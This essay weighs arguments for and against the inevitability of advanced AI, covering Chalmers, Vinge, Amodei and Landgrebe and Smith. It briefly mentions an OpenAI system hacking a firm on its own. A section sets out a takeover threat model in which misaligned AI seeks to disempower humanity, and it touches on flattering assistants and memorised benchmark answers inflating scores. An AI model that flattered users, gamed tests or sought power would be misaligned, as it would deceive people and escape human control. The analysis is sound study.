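# Is Advanced AI Inevitable? The Arguments and Their Premises

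## What does it mean to say that advanced AI is inevitable?

To say that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is inevitable is to say that somebody will build machines as capable as people, or far more capable, no matter what anyone chooses to do. Some who make this claim give a date, while others say only that it will happen eventually. A company head who believes the claim has a reason to try to build the machine first. A safety researcher who believes it will try to make the arrival go well and see no point in trying to prevent it. Opponents answer that people build AI, at great expense, and can stop building it.

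Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds capable humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all of those tasks. Transformative AI is AI that affects society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Because this last term is defined by effects rather than abilities, a system could transform the economy while still failing at things any competent adult can do, and an AGI that never left the laboratory might transform very little. Usage varies, however, and *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) uses AGI to mean something that matches or surpasses human intelligence "across a range of different tasks", without claiming to define it precisely. Some present systems arguably fit that looser description already.

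As of December 2026, no AI system matches capable people across nearly all cognitive tasks, but the best systems outdo experts at some very hard tasks. In November, Levent Alpoge of the AI company Anthropic posted on his website a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had guided the company's model Claude through. Many regarded this as the hardest open problem in mathematics (Giella, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, 2026). In July, technology from OpenAI, another AI company, hacked a firm on its own, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026).

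### Eventually, or by a date

Given enough time, almost anything possible will happen, since even a small yearly chance adds up if it never shrinks. "AI is inevitable" may therefore be true but give us almost no information about this century. *On Inevitability* (Borretti, 2026) makes the point with human extinction, which thermodynamics eventually guarantees. Borretti uses the parody "I'm going to die someday, so why not today?" to illustrate the fallacy of going from "this will happen eventually" to "so we might as well build it now".

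He repairs this by attaching a number. An event is "n-inevitable" if it is bound to happen within n years, so someone might say AGI is 5-inevitable and superintelligence is 10-inevitable. This is an improvement because whatever is 10-inevitable is also 100-inevitable, but not the reverse, and a good argument about the year 2126 may not support a claim about 2031. The number also makes it possible to refute the claim, at least in one direction: if n years pass and nobody has built the technology, the claim was false.

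Borretti then denies that superintelligence is n-inevitable for small n, mainly because so few people can build it. He says that two companies in one city lead the field, spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance it slightly, and hire from each other out of the same small pool of researchers. No one is close to building a superintelligence alone on a laptop. He adds that the spread of nuclear weapons once looked far harder to prevent, when Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all wanted them.

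The argument has force for the next few years but weakens over time, because AI development is concentrated due to its expense, and expensive technologies tend to get cheaper. Borretti also counts China as a contestant, so a lasting halt would take at least two governments, not just one city council. He has shown that a halt is feasible, which is different from showing that anyone is likely to impose one. Calling advanced AI "inevitable" obscures that difference.

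### Forecast and fatalism

A person who calls AGI inevitable may mean only that people will very probably choose to build it. That is a forecast. Fatalism is the claim that their choices make no difference. A little notation keeps the two apart. Let B stand for "somebody builds AGI within n years", and let *a* stand for any course that governments, companies and voters could take between them. Then

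P(B) = Σ P(*a*) × P(B | *a*),

where the sum runs over all the courses, P(*a*) is the chance that people take course *a*, and P(B | *a*) is the chance of AGI if they do. The forecaster asserts that P(B) is high. The fatalist asserts that P(B | *a*) is high for every *a*, an enforced worldwide ban included.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 90% chance that no government stops the work and a 10% chance of an effective ban. If the probability of AGI within twenty years is 95% in the first case and 10% in the second, the overall probability is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 86.5%. AGI is then very likely within twenty years, but only because people will probably not choose a ban. It would be badly wrong to conclude that nothing can be done about it, because a ban would cut the probability from 95% to 10%.

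Many statements sound more fatalistic than they are. "AGI is coming unless we act" predicts AGI only if nobody acts. "If we don't build it, China will" means that one country can't prevent AGI by holding back, which leaves open what the two countries could do together. Borretti replies that if Americans can understand why superintelligence would be a catastrophe, so can the Chinese, and neither side gains by destroying itself. A real fatalist needs a reason why even joint action would fail. One such reason is technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic. Another is that competition is unstoppable.

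### Invention, use and effects

It also matters whether the claim is about the invention of a machine, its spread through society or the consequences of that spread, because people can stop or reverse a later stage after an earlier one has happened. In *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* (2024), the philosopher Nir Eisikovits focuses on the spread. He describes advocates who tell firms that they will fall behind without AI, teachers that students who cannot use it will not find jobs, and defence ministries that China and Russia are already investing in it. He responds with the example of smartphones. Americans treated phones and their social media apps as a fact of life for some fifteen years, but then evidence of harm to teenagers built up, and school districts across the country began to ban phones.

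The example counts against claims that a technology's use is inevitable, but not against claims that its invention is, because the phones still exist and most adults still carry one. That is encouraging for someone who fears that AI will displace the student essay, but not much comfort to someone who fears that a single superintelligent system could escape human control, since on that view the invention is the dangerous step and it would be too late to change course afterwards.

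### From Butler to the company leaders

The idea that machines must overtake us is older than the computer. The earliest text in this tradition, *Darwin Among the Machines*, is a mock-solemn letter that the novelist Samuel Butler wrote to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863. It described machinery as a new kingdom of life, evolving at "gigantic strides" while animals and plants evolved slowly. Man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and the outcome was "simply a question of time". Butler then demanded the destruction of every machine on earth. If anyone objected that this was impossible, he wrote, the objection proved that human servitude had already begun.

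Four decades later the American historian Henry Adams tried to quantify the process. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), he estimated that the useful power the world drew from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked the rate against ocean steamers. Halving the 30,000 horsepower of a 1905 liner for each decade back to 1835 gives 234 horsepower, which he thought accurate enough. He extended the law to thought, called resistance to it "futile and fatal", and expected every American alive in 2000 to control unlimited power. He admitted that if the mind behaved like a vegetable, it would reach its limits of growth. Fisher and Severini recount that in 1909 he predicted the curve would become a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest.

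Adams offered no mechanism specific to intelligent machines, but I. J. Good, a British statistician and wartime codebreaker, did. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion" in which AI improves itself at an accelerating rate. Good thought human survival depended on building the machine early, which does not imply that building it is inevitable. He also thought someone would probably build it in the twentieth century, but no one did. By 1998 he had changed his mind about the benefits. In a biographical note quoted in Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Good suspected that "survival"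 should read "extinction", and held that international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge combined these ideas into a doctrine. In a 1983 column for the magazine *Omni*, quoted in SF Dictionary's *Singularity*, he wrote that "we will soon create intelligences greater than our own" and that history would then reach "a kind of singularity", a point beyond which we can't foresee anything. He made the full argument ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993). He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

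Fisher and Severini find three mechanisms in Vinge's 1993 paper: steadily accelerating technology, an eventual intelligence explosion, and the human desire for competitive advantage. Only the last was new to his thinking, and the inevitability claim rests on it. He argued that every advance in automation brings such economic, military and even artistic advantage that a law against it merely ensures that somebody else achieves it first. Progress would continue, he wrote, even if every government understood the threat and lived "in deadly fear of it". This is fatalism in the strict sense, and his argument does not fully support it. The advantage of defecting explains why one country's ban would fail, but not why all the world's governments, equally frightened, could not enforce a common one.

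Vinge was more careful elsewhere in the same paper. His central claim, "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", is conditional, and he described how the condition might fail. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the hardware of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude short of the brain, and progress could level off before the gap closed. He also thought that people kept some freedom to set the initial conditions, when small actions could have large effects. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a 2007 talk titled "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

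The people who now run AI companies speak in much the same terms, though less consistently. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that humanity is entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable", by which he meant the arrival of powerful AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI announced in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that "the takeoff has started". In July 2026 he said the singularity had arrived, but in December he put humanity "on the eve" of it, as Sanders reported in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (2026).

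Yet in that December interview Altman also called for limits on how fast and how far AI may improve itself. A week earlier, he and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman had asked AI companies to agree on a limit to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards before each step up, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Giella reported that Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, expects superintelligence soon but calls it "lazy thinking" to portray it as inevitable. These forecasters think that choices matter, at least over how capable the machines become. But O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accuses the industry's "prophets" of claiming both that superintelligence is coming regardless and that only they can keep the public safe from it.

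### Transformationalists and skeptics

Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, classify people in this debate by what they expect and how sure they are. "Transformationalists" believe that AGI is on the horizon and will profoundly change society, for better or worse. Strong transformationalists consider this certain. They include Vinge, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose "law of accelerating returns" projects exponential progress across the whole history of technology, and Altman, who in 2021 called the coming future "unstoppable". Weak transformationalists consider it only likely. Fisher and Severini's example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who said in 2009 that the prospect depended on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible, and allowed that neither is guaranteed.

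"Skeptics" doubt that AI can or will live up to these expectations. Weak skeptics accept that long-run forecasts of technology are possible but think the transformationalists have used the wrong model. Theodore Modis, who fits growth curves to historical data, argues that anything under competitive pressure eventually levels off. Strong skeptics reject long-run forecasting itself. Margaret Boden, a philosopher of AI, thought AGI faced too many obstacles for long-range prediction to be worth much, and the economist Daron Acemoglu refused to estimate AI's effects more than ten years ahead.

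Fisher and Severini argue that everyone in this debate must answer three questions, openly or not, and that science can settle none of them. Can intelligence exist outside biology, and could we recognise it if it did? Over what span of time do predictions about technology make sense? Will innovation speed up, hold steady or stall as the obstacles to it multiply? The disagreement between Kurzweil and Modis is their best evidence that the debate is not mainly about engineering. Much of the data in Kurzweil's best-known book came from Modis's research. They disagree over whether largely the same record shows an exponential curve or the middle of an S-shaped one, and the two curves look alike until the S-shaped one starts to level off.

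They suspect that the weak position depends on the strong one. In 2014 Bostrom set aside the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relied on surveys of experts, who put human-level machine intelligence around mid-century or sooner. But about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run, and in the more recent survey only 31% of those asked replied. People who attend these conferences and answer these surveys probably already take AGI seriously. This is a fair reason to discount the surveys, but it does not show that the respondents got their dates from Vinge or Kurzweil.

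At least part of this can be tested, despite the claim that none of it can. Experiments may never show whether a machine truly understands anything, but people can measure AGI in the sense of performance on cognitive tasks. How much history matters depends on Borretti's n. A claim about the next five years depends mostly on chips, money, methods and the decisions of a few companies and governments, and there is plenty of evidence about these. A claim about the next hundred years has to assume that technological progress will continue as it has, so the two sides are then arguing about history, as Fisher and Severini say.

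## What steps lead from today's AI to utopia or catastrophe?

People who expect AI to end poverty and people who expect it to end humanity both start from today's systems, and both need roughly the same six premises to reach their conclusions:

1. Possibility: a machine with human-level general intelligence can exist.
2. Progress: present lines of research will reach that level within the period in question.
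3. Development: if people can build such AI, somebody will.
4. Self-improvement: human-level AI will soon lead to far more capable AI.
5. Transformation: AI that capable will change the economy and society profoundly.
6. Outcome: the change will be, on the whole, catastrophic or wonderful.

The first three premises make up the inevitability claim, and the other three concern what happens next. The progress premise has to mean that research will reach human-level AI if people continue it, since otherwise it would already include the development premise. The premises also need different kinds of evidence. Physics and the philosophy of mind bear on possibility, while development depends on markets and governments, so someone who is rightly sure of the first premise may not be justified in being sure of the third.

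Few writers defend all six. Most argue hard for one or two and assume the rest.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's idea of an intelligence explosion into an explicit argument. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls a system "AI" if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" if it is more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" if it is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. AI++ is his term for superintelligence. The argument runs:

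1. People will create AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

In David Chalmers's argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. He wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat more than half.

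The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard the argument as a talk, wrote for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that "absent defeaters" meant only "absent anything that may get in the way". He also complained that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. In the published paper, Chalmers defines all three terms. He also defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using an ability they have to create intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a ban would be a defeater. But if it turned out that nobody can make a machine more intelligent than a person, that would make the second premise false rather than count as a defeater, so the argument is more than "it will happen unless it doesn't".

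The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because getting better at reproducing does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain in software is not clearly extendible either, because beyond some point a more faithful copy is no more intelligent. This is a problem for Chalmers because brain emulation is one of his two main reasons for accepting the first premise. He replies that emulated brains would help people find an extendible method, and that machine learning probably is one. The second reply now matters more because today's leading systems come from machine learning.

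The argument depends mostly on its third premise. If people build a system 10% more intelligent than themselves, and each system can build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows by a factor of 1.1ⁿ over n generations. If superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, 49 generations are enough. This assumes a "proportionality thesis", that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the first gain is instead 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on, each system still designs a better one, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%, so they never reach superintelligence.

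The argument does not require intelligence to be a single thing. An ability such as programming could replace intelligence in the argument if better programmers can create even better ones. But other abilities would then improve only to the extent that programming ability is linked to them, or to the skill of building systems that have them. Chalmers finds such a link more plausible for science than for happiness.

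Chalmers leaves out the development premise. His three premises could all still be true if every government banned AI tomorrow and enforced the ban. He thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, with people or machines choosing not to continue. In a review of arguments for catastrophe, published in *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) reply that any such restraint will probably be local and temporary without a global body able to enforce a permanent moratorium on building such systems. They also find little comfort in the other defeaters, since a disaster that ended AI research for good would itself be a global catastrophe. When Chalmers raised the question at the West Point military academy, cadets and staff generally agreed that the US government would not try to prevent AI, for fear that a foreign power would build it first. His argument amounts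 to a claim that AI is inevitable only if one adds political judgements like these.

### Disempowerment by 2100

In 2024 a philosopher published a more alarming argument, which concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Humanity is permanently disempowered if it can never again determine its own future. Extinction would count, but so would living as chimpanzees do now, under conditions that another species sets. The argument has five premises:

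1. By 2100, people will be capable of building AI that is capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
2. If they are capable of building it by then, somebody will have built it by then.
3. If somebody builds such AI by 2100, some AI of this kind will be misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its designers intended.
4. If misaligned AI of this kind exists by 2100, some of it will try to disempower humanity.
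5. If such an AI tries, humanity will be permanently disempowered by 2100.

Each premise after the first starts from the result of the one before. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one of the five premises.

In this argument, an AI is "capable" of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed whenever it tried. Magnus Carlsen is capable of beating an amateur at chess in this sense, although he might choose to lose. In ordinary speech, a fair chance of success might be enough. The stricter sense makes the fifth premise almost true by definition. It could be false only if an AI made its attempt before 2100 and succeeded afterwards. But the first premise becomes harder to support, because it now requires that people could build a machine that would win, not merely one that might.

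"Capable" has a similar meaning when applied to the builders. The first premise is that people would succeed in building this AI if they put enough effort into it and too little into stopping it. The second is that they will behave this way. The reasons given are commercial and military advantage, and the expectation that computing power will become so cheap that many companies, states and eventually small groups could build it. That expectation also supports the third premise, because a single misaligned system is enough to make it true, so the second and third premises are not independent. Both would be much weaker if the necessary chips stayed scarce and a few governments controlled them.

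The fourth premise is that a misaligned AI able to take over would try to. The reasoning is that power helps with almost any goal. But a system can be slightly misaligned, like an assistant that flatters its users, without having any goal that a takeover would serve. Getting from the third premise to the fourth therefore requires a claim about how strongly advanced AI will pursue its goals, as well as whether those goals are the intended ones.

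None of the five premises requires an intelligence explosion, or even AGI. An AI that surpassed people only in some areas that bring power, such as hacking, military strategy and persuasion, might be enough. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one copy, so whoever could train such a system could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies. Rapid self-improvement would make the first premise easier to believe, but the argument does not depend on the proportionality thesis.

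### The fixed course of technology

Some of the strongest claims of inevitability come from people who want full automation. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, set out the view behind Mechanize, their company, which aims to automate work. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. People may put up barriers, but these only delay its arrival at the bottom. Their essay makes four claims:

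1. People discover the "tech tree", the order in which inventions depend on earlier ones. They do not design it.
2. People do not control their technological trajectory. They can delay a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages, but they cannot forgo it.
3. AI that fully replaces human workers offers such advantages, so somebody will build it.
4. Full automation is desirable, so it is better to hasten it than to delay it.

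The evidence given for the first two claims is historical, mainly simultaneous inventions and failed bans. The argument depends more on the second claim, because a fixed order of invention limits what people can build next but doesn't show that they will keep building. For example, people had to learn to grind lenses before they could invent the telescope, but having that skill didn't oblige them to invent it.

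That further argument applies only to some technologies. Barnett and colleagues accept that the United States nearly ended nuclear power, but they say this was easy because coal, gas and other sources could replace it. They also accept that the world has so far refrained from human cloning, which would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage. The third claim therefore depends on AI being different from both.

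Their example is cleaning a room. A better vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm still needs a person in every room, whereas a thousand autonomous robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They think the same holds for virtually every job, and that any nation that refused AI would quickly fall far behind. The example is a good reason to expect full automation to be profitable. The claim about nations also depends on whether the gains would come so quickly that no country could safely wait, which is a separate question.

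After arguing that full automation is inevitable, they give separate reasons for wanting it: material abundance, longer lives, and perhaps an end to chronic pain. They judge that these benefits will probably far outweigh the downsides, but they don't include misaligned AI among those downsides.

### The hopeful chain

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), makes a more guarded case for optimism. He does not number his premises, but they come to something like this:

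1. Powerful AI will arrive reasonably soon.
2. Millions of copies of it will do nearly everything that researchers do, faster than people can.
3. In biology and some other fields, more intelligence will bring much faster progress.
4. Governments, companies and charities will spread the benefits widely.
5. Nothing will go badly wrong.
6. Therefore, within five to ten years of its arrival, people will have defeated most diseases and lifted billions out of poverty.

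By powerful AI he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks. He thought it could come as early as 2026 or take much longer, and in the essay he assumes that it comes. He says that AI development "seems inevitable" because market forces drive it, but adds "unless the risks derail everything".

The third premise is the one he argues for. He estimates that major discoveries, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, come about once a year and drive more than half of all progress in biology. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and often years after they became possible. He infers that skill is in short supply, and guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries ten times as fast. At that rate, five to ten years would bring 50 to 100 years of progress, which he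 calls the "compressed 21st century". He doubts that AI could achieve a century of progress in one year, because cells take time to grow and some experiments depend on the results of others.

He uses the same reasoning to play down self-improvement. In a footnote, he says powerful AI will probably help create still more powerful AI, but this will matter less than people imagine because factors other than intelligence will come to limit progress. His argument therefore doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion either.

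His confidence falls as he moves from medicine to politics. He is hopeful, though not confident, that AI can bring rapid economic growth to poor countries. He sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour democracy or peace, because it can help both sides of a conflict. The essay describes what could happen "if everything goes right", so its fifth premise is an assumption he does not try to prove.

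Altman gives more weight to self-improvement in *The Gentle Singularity*. He argues that present AI already helps researchers build better AI, which he calls a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". Robots that build more robots, chip factories and data centres would add a second feedback loop. He expects intelligence and energy to become abundant in the 2030s, and says that with these "(and good governance)" people could in theory have anything else. He also wants developers to solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably pursues what people collectively want, and then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available. The good outcome he describes depends heavily on good governance and on solving alignment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in a reply, *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, that Altman is trying to convince readers that everything will be fine, when by default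 it will not be.

### Where the hopeful and the fearful part

The table shows how each argument handles the six premises.

| Premise | Chalmers | Disempowerment argument | Barnett and colleagues | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Argues for it from brain emulation and evolution | Part of premise 1 | Asserts that a machine can in principle do any task | Assumes it |
| Progress | Within centuries | By 2100 | In the long run, with no date | Assumes it, reasonably soon |
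| Development | Sets it aside with "absent defeaters" | Premise 2 | The main claim | "Seems inevitable", unless the risks derail it |
| Self-improvement | The main claim | Not needed | Not used | Probable, but with limited effect |
| Transformation | Expects an enormous impact | AI able to take control | Automation of virtually all jobs | 50 to 100 years of biology in 5 to 10 |
| Outcome | Leaves it open | Catastrophic | Probably wonderful | Wonderful if everything goes right |

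The fearful argument and the two hopeful ones agree that people can build very capable AI, that somebody probably will, and that it will have enormous effects. They disagree only in the last row. A reader could accept both everything Amodei says about biology and the last three premises of the disempowerment argument, because a system that can cure cancer may also be able to take control. Amodei recognises this, and describes the risks as the only thing standing between humanity and a fundamentally positive future.

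An objection to one of the early premises therefore counts against both utopia and catastrophe. If progress stalls well short of human level, AI will neither kill everyone nor double the human lifespan. Someone who dismisses the dangers because they believe AGI is impossible cannot also promise that it will cure diseases. An objection to the claim that AI will be misaligned counts only against this kind of catastrophe, and it strengthens the argument for utopia.

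### A critic's version

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, gave an unsympathetic reconstruction of Nick Bostrom's case for the danger of superintelligence in a talk published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). He also lists six premises, but they are not the six above:

1. Thinking minds exist.
2. The brain is an ordinary, if very complicated, arrangement of matter, so people could in principle copy it.
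3. Many other kinds of mind are possible, and nothing caps intelligence at the human level.
4. Computers can still become much smaller and faster.
5. An artificial mind would work and redesign itself at the speed of electronics, without years of schooling.
6. Whatever its goals, it would want to improve itself.

The conclusion is a runaway process that ends in disaster. Cegłowski finds several of the premises easy to accept. He compares the third to speed. Before industry, a cheetah might have seemed as fast as anything could be, but evolution had no direct way to produce a motorcycle.

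His first four premises concern what is possible, and the last two concern self-improvement. He includes no premise that anybody will build the machine, or by when, or that its goals will be harmful, although he mentions harmful goals as an assumption when he introduces the argument. A defender of the case for catastrophe would have to add premises about development and outcomes to reach its conclusion. The list is still a good summary of how the case can sound to an outsider, as a series of modest claims about physics followed by a prediction that the world will end.

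Two of his objections show where the missing premises matter. One is that the term "general intelligence" is too vague. It can mean humanlike reasoning, skill at designing AI or the ability to model people, and an argument may be persuasive only because it shifts from one meaning to another. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, replied in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) that the substance changes little if one avoids the term and talks about particular abilities. Chalmers's version of the argument, built on programming ability, supports this reply, but one then has to show that the abilities rise together.

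Cegłowski's other objection is that a very intelligent machine might not want to do much. His example is a roommate, the most brilliant person he ever met, who lay around playing *World of Warcraft*. MIRI replied that companies can profit from systems that solve more and more practical problems, and have no comparable reason to build a perfect *World of Warcraft* player. This is a good reply, but it depends on what companies will choose to build, so it relies on the development premise, which Cegłowski's list leaves out.

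### Three common slips

People often go from "can" to "will" without noticing the gap. Bales and colleagues point out that Chalmers and Bostrom both understand that recursive improvement could be possible and yet never occur, which is why Chalmers includes a clause about defeaters. The disempowerment argument depends on this step twice, once for the builders in its second premise and once for the machines in its fourth. Popular accounts tend to be less careful. TechRadar, a technology news site, reported that Altman's post revealed how AGI "is now inevitable", although Altman never uses that word in it. In *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligence, the reviewer finds them most convincing on what a superintelligence could do to humanity, but complains that they leave several later premises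 unstated and undefended.

Even if someone will build advanced AI, it does not follow that we should. Somebody will probably steal an unlocked bicycle, but that does not justify stealing it yourself. Barnett and colleagues avoid this fallacy by arguing separately that automation is good. But early in their essay they say that the only real choice is whether to hasten the revolution or wait for others to start it. If so, the choice depends on whether sooner is better, which inevitability cannot settle. If full automation will go well however it comes about, there is a case for speed. If it will go well only once developers have learned to control it, its inevitability is a reason to use the remaining time to learn how, and to slow down where possible. A company can also argue that it would build AI more safely than its rivals, but then it has to show that it would, and that joining the race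 will not make everyone else less careful.

The third slip is to go from the long run to a near date, and Borretti's n makes it easy to spot. Barnett and colleagues argue only that full automation will come "in the long-run". Chalmers allowed centuries, because he thought the usual estimates in decades were too bold. Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book, by contrast, put human-level AI around 2029 and the merging of humans with computers around 2045, according to Fortune (2026). Such dates need evidence about computing power, methods and money, which no argument about what is possible in principle can supply. A case for preparing now doesn't have to assume that AI will arrive soon, either. MIRI argued in 2017 that starting late could do great harm if the dangers are hard to avert, while starting early would do little harm even if they turn out to be easy to avert.

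The opposite mistake is to infer too much from failed forecasts. Good's forecast failed, and so did Yudkowsky's 1996 forecast of a singularity by 2021, which he later abandoned. These failures are a reason to distrust confident dates, but they don't weaken the premise that such a machine is possible, and they are very little evidence about whether somebody will build one by 2100.

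## Can a machine match human intelligence at all?

Most people who call advanced AI inevitable take the possibility premise for granted. When they defend it, they usually give a short argument about the brain:

1. The human brain is a finite physical system.
2. Physical laws govern how it changes from one moment to the next.
3. A computer can simulate any finite physical system, as accurately as anyone likes.
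4. Therefore a computer can reproduce whatever a brain does, including its intelligent behaviour.

Someone who thinks the mind is partly immaterial will reject the argument at the start. Most critics accept that the brain is physical but dispute the claim about simulation, or what people infer from it.

### Simulating a brain

In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proposed that a simple idealised computer, now called a Turing machine, can compute anything a person could work out by following a mechanical procedure. This thesis covers only such procedures, so it does not imply that a computer can simulate a storm or a brain. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger principle, now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. An ordinary Turing machine can't do this exactly for quantum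 systems, so he introduced the universal quantum computer, which can. If this principle is true, a quantum computer could simulate how a brain changes over time.

The principle is an unproven conjecture about physics. It also leaves open how long the calculation would take and how anyone would determine the brain's initial state. These are serious obstacles to simulating a brain atom by atom, but the possibility premise does not require such a simulation.

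Some people appeal instead to the universal approximation theorems, which concern neural networks, the kind of program behind today's leading AI. For any continuous function f, any closed and bounded set of inputs, and any margin of error ε > 0, some network g(x) = C·σ(Ax + b) stays within ε of f on all those inputs. Training sets the numbers in A, b and C, while σ is a fixed function that can be almost anything except a polynomial. So if intelligent behaviour is such a function, from situations to responses, some network can approximate it as closely as anyone likes. But a large enough table of answers could do the same, and the theorems don't guarantee that training will find the right network or that the network will be small enough to build.

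The brain may be the best evidence that a machine could match human intelligence. Evolution produced a generally intelligent system from ordinary matter, without any understanding of how intelligence works. It would be surprising if cells were the only material that could support such intelligence, although this doesn't show that people can find another.

### Landgrebe and Smith's case for impossibility

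The AI researcher Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, revised in 2025) that AGI is mathematically impossible. They defend the argument against critics in an October 2026 essay, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026). They are materialists, and do not claim that the mind contains anything beyond physics. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models. Human intelligence comes from a complex system that evolves, never settles into equilibrium and behaves differently in each new context. They argue that mathematics can model such systems only partially, so no program can reproduce their behavior.

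The formal core of the argument is ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long run equals the average across all possible runs. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process, in which a gambler's wealth is multiplied each round by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged across all gamblers, wealth grows by 5% a round. But a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 0.9, so a typical gambler loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, the average is about 131 times the original stake, while the typical gambler has about 0.5% of it left.

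Machine learning adjusts a program until its average error on past examples is low. The usual guarantee that the program will also do well on new examples assumes the new ones come from the same distribution as the old. If human life is non-ergodic and keeps producing new kinds of situations, the guarantee no longer holds.

They make three replies to the physicalist argument. First, the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle is unproven. Second, simulating a brain would require knowing the state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and the surroundings they exchange energy with. Third, even a perfect simulation would follow only one course the brain might take, and would not predict an open environment.

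The point about measurement is a good reason not to expect anyone to copy a particular brain in this way, but an AGI does not have to be a copy of anyone. The complaint about prediction is weaker, because every person also follows a single course through life and can't predict an open environment. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that the human brain responds well to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and that this is what intelligence is. So at least one physical system does this without the statistical guarantee that they find missing in machine learning. To show that AGI is impossible, they would have to show that nobody can build an intelligent system without first having an adequate model of a whole human being, but evolution produced human intelligence without such a model.

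Landgrebe and Smith also reject the evidence from benchmarks, the standard tests on which AI scores keep rising. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which the top systems scored near 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. OpenAI also found that models from several companies could reproduce some published solutions from memory. When other researchers built a version with private code, leading models scored about 23%, though Landgrebe and Smith note that its tasks were also longer and harder.

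These are good reasons to distrust that benchmark. Leaked solutions inflate scores, though some of the flawed tests lower them by rejecting correct programs. Landgrebe and Smith accept that a bad benchmark cannot show that an ability is absent, and that the audits do not directly support their thesis.

Landgrebe and Smith do predict that machines will fail on material unlike anything in their training data. Later the same month, AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture of computer science, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Neither result can have been in the training data, because nobody had found it before. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics has explicit rules, unlike a conversation or a battle, but that would be a much narrower claim than their original prediction.

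### The intractability proof

Another objection is that, even if the mind is a kind of computation, nobody could find the right program in time. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024), a fictional engineer, Dr Ingenia, tries to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. She can have as many error-free samples as she wants and use any learning method, present or future, but her program can't be longer than a limit K.

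Her task is easy by design. Describe each situation *s* in n bits. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s the set of those that a person might show in *s*. She must find a program, no longer than K, that picks a behaviour from B_s with probability at least

|B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. If ten of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing works 1% of the time, and she only has to beat that by a small margin ε(n). She doesn't have to succeed on every attempt, as long as her chance of success is not negligible.

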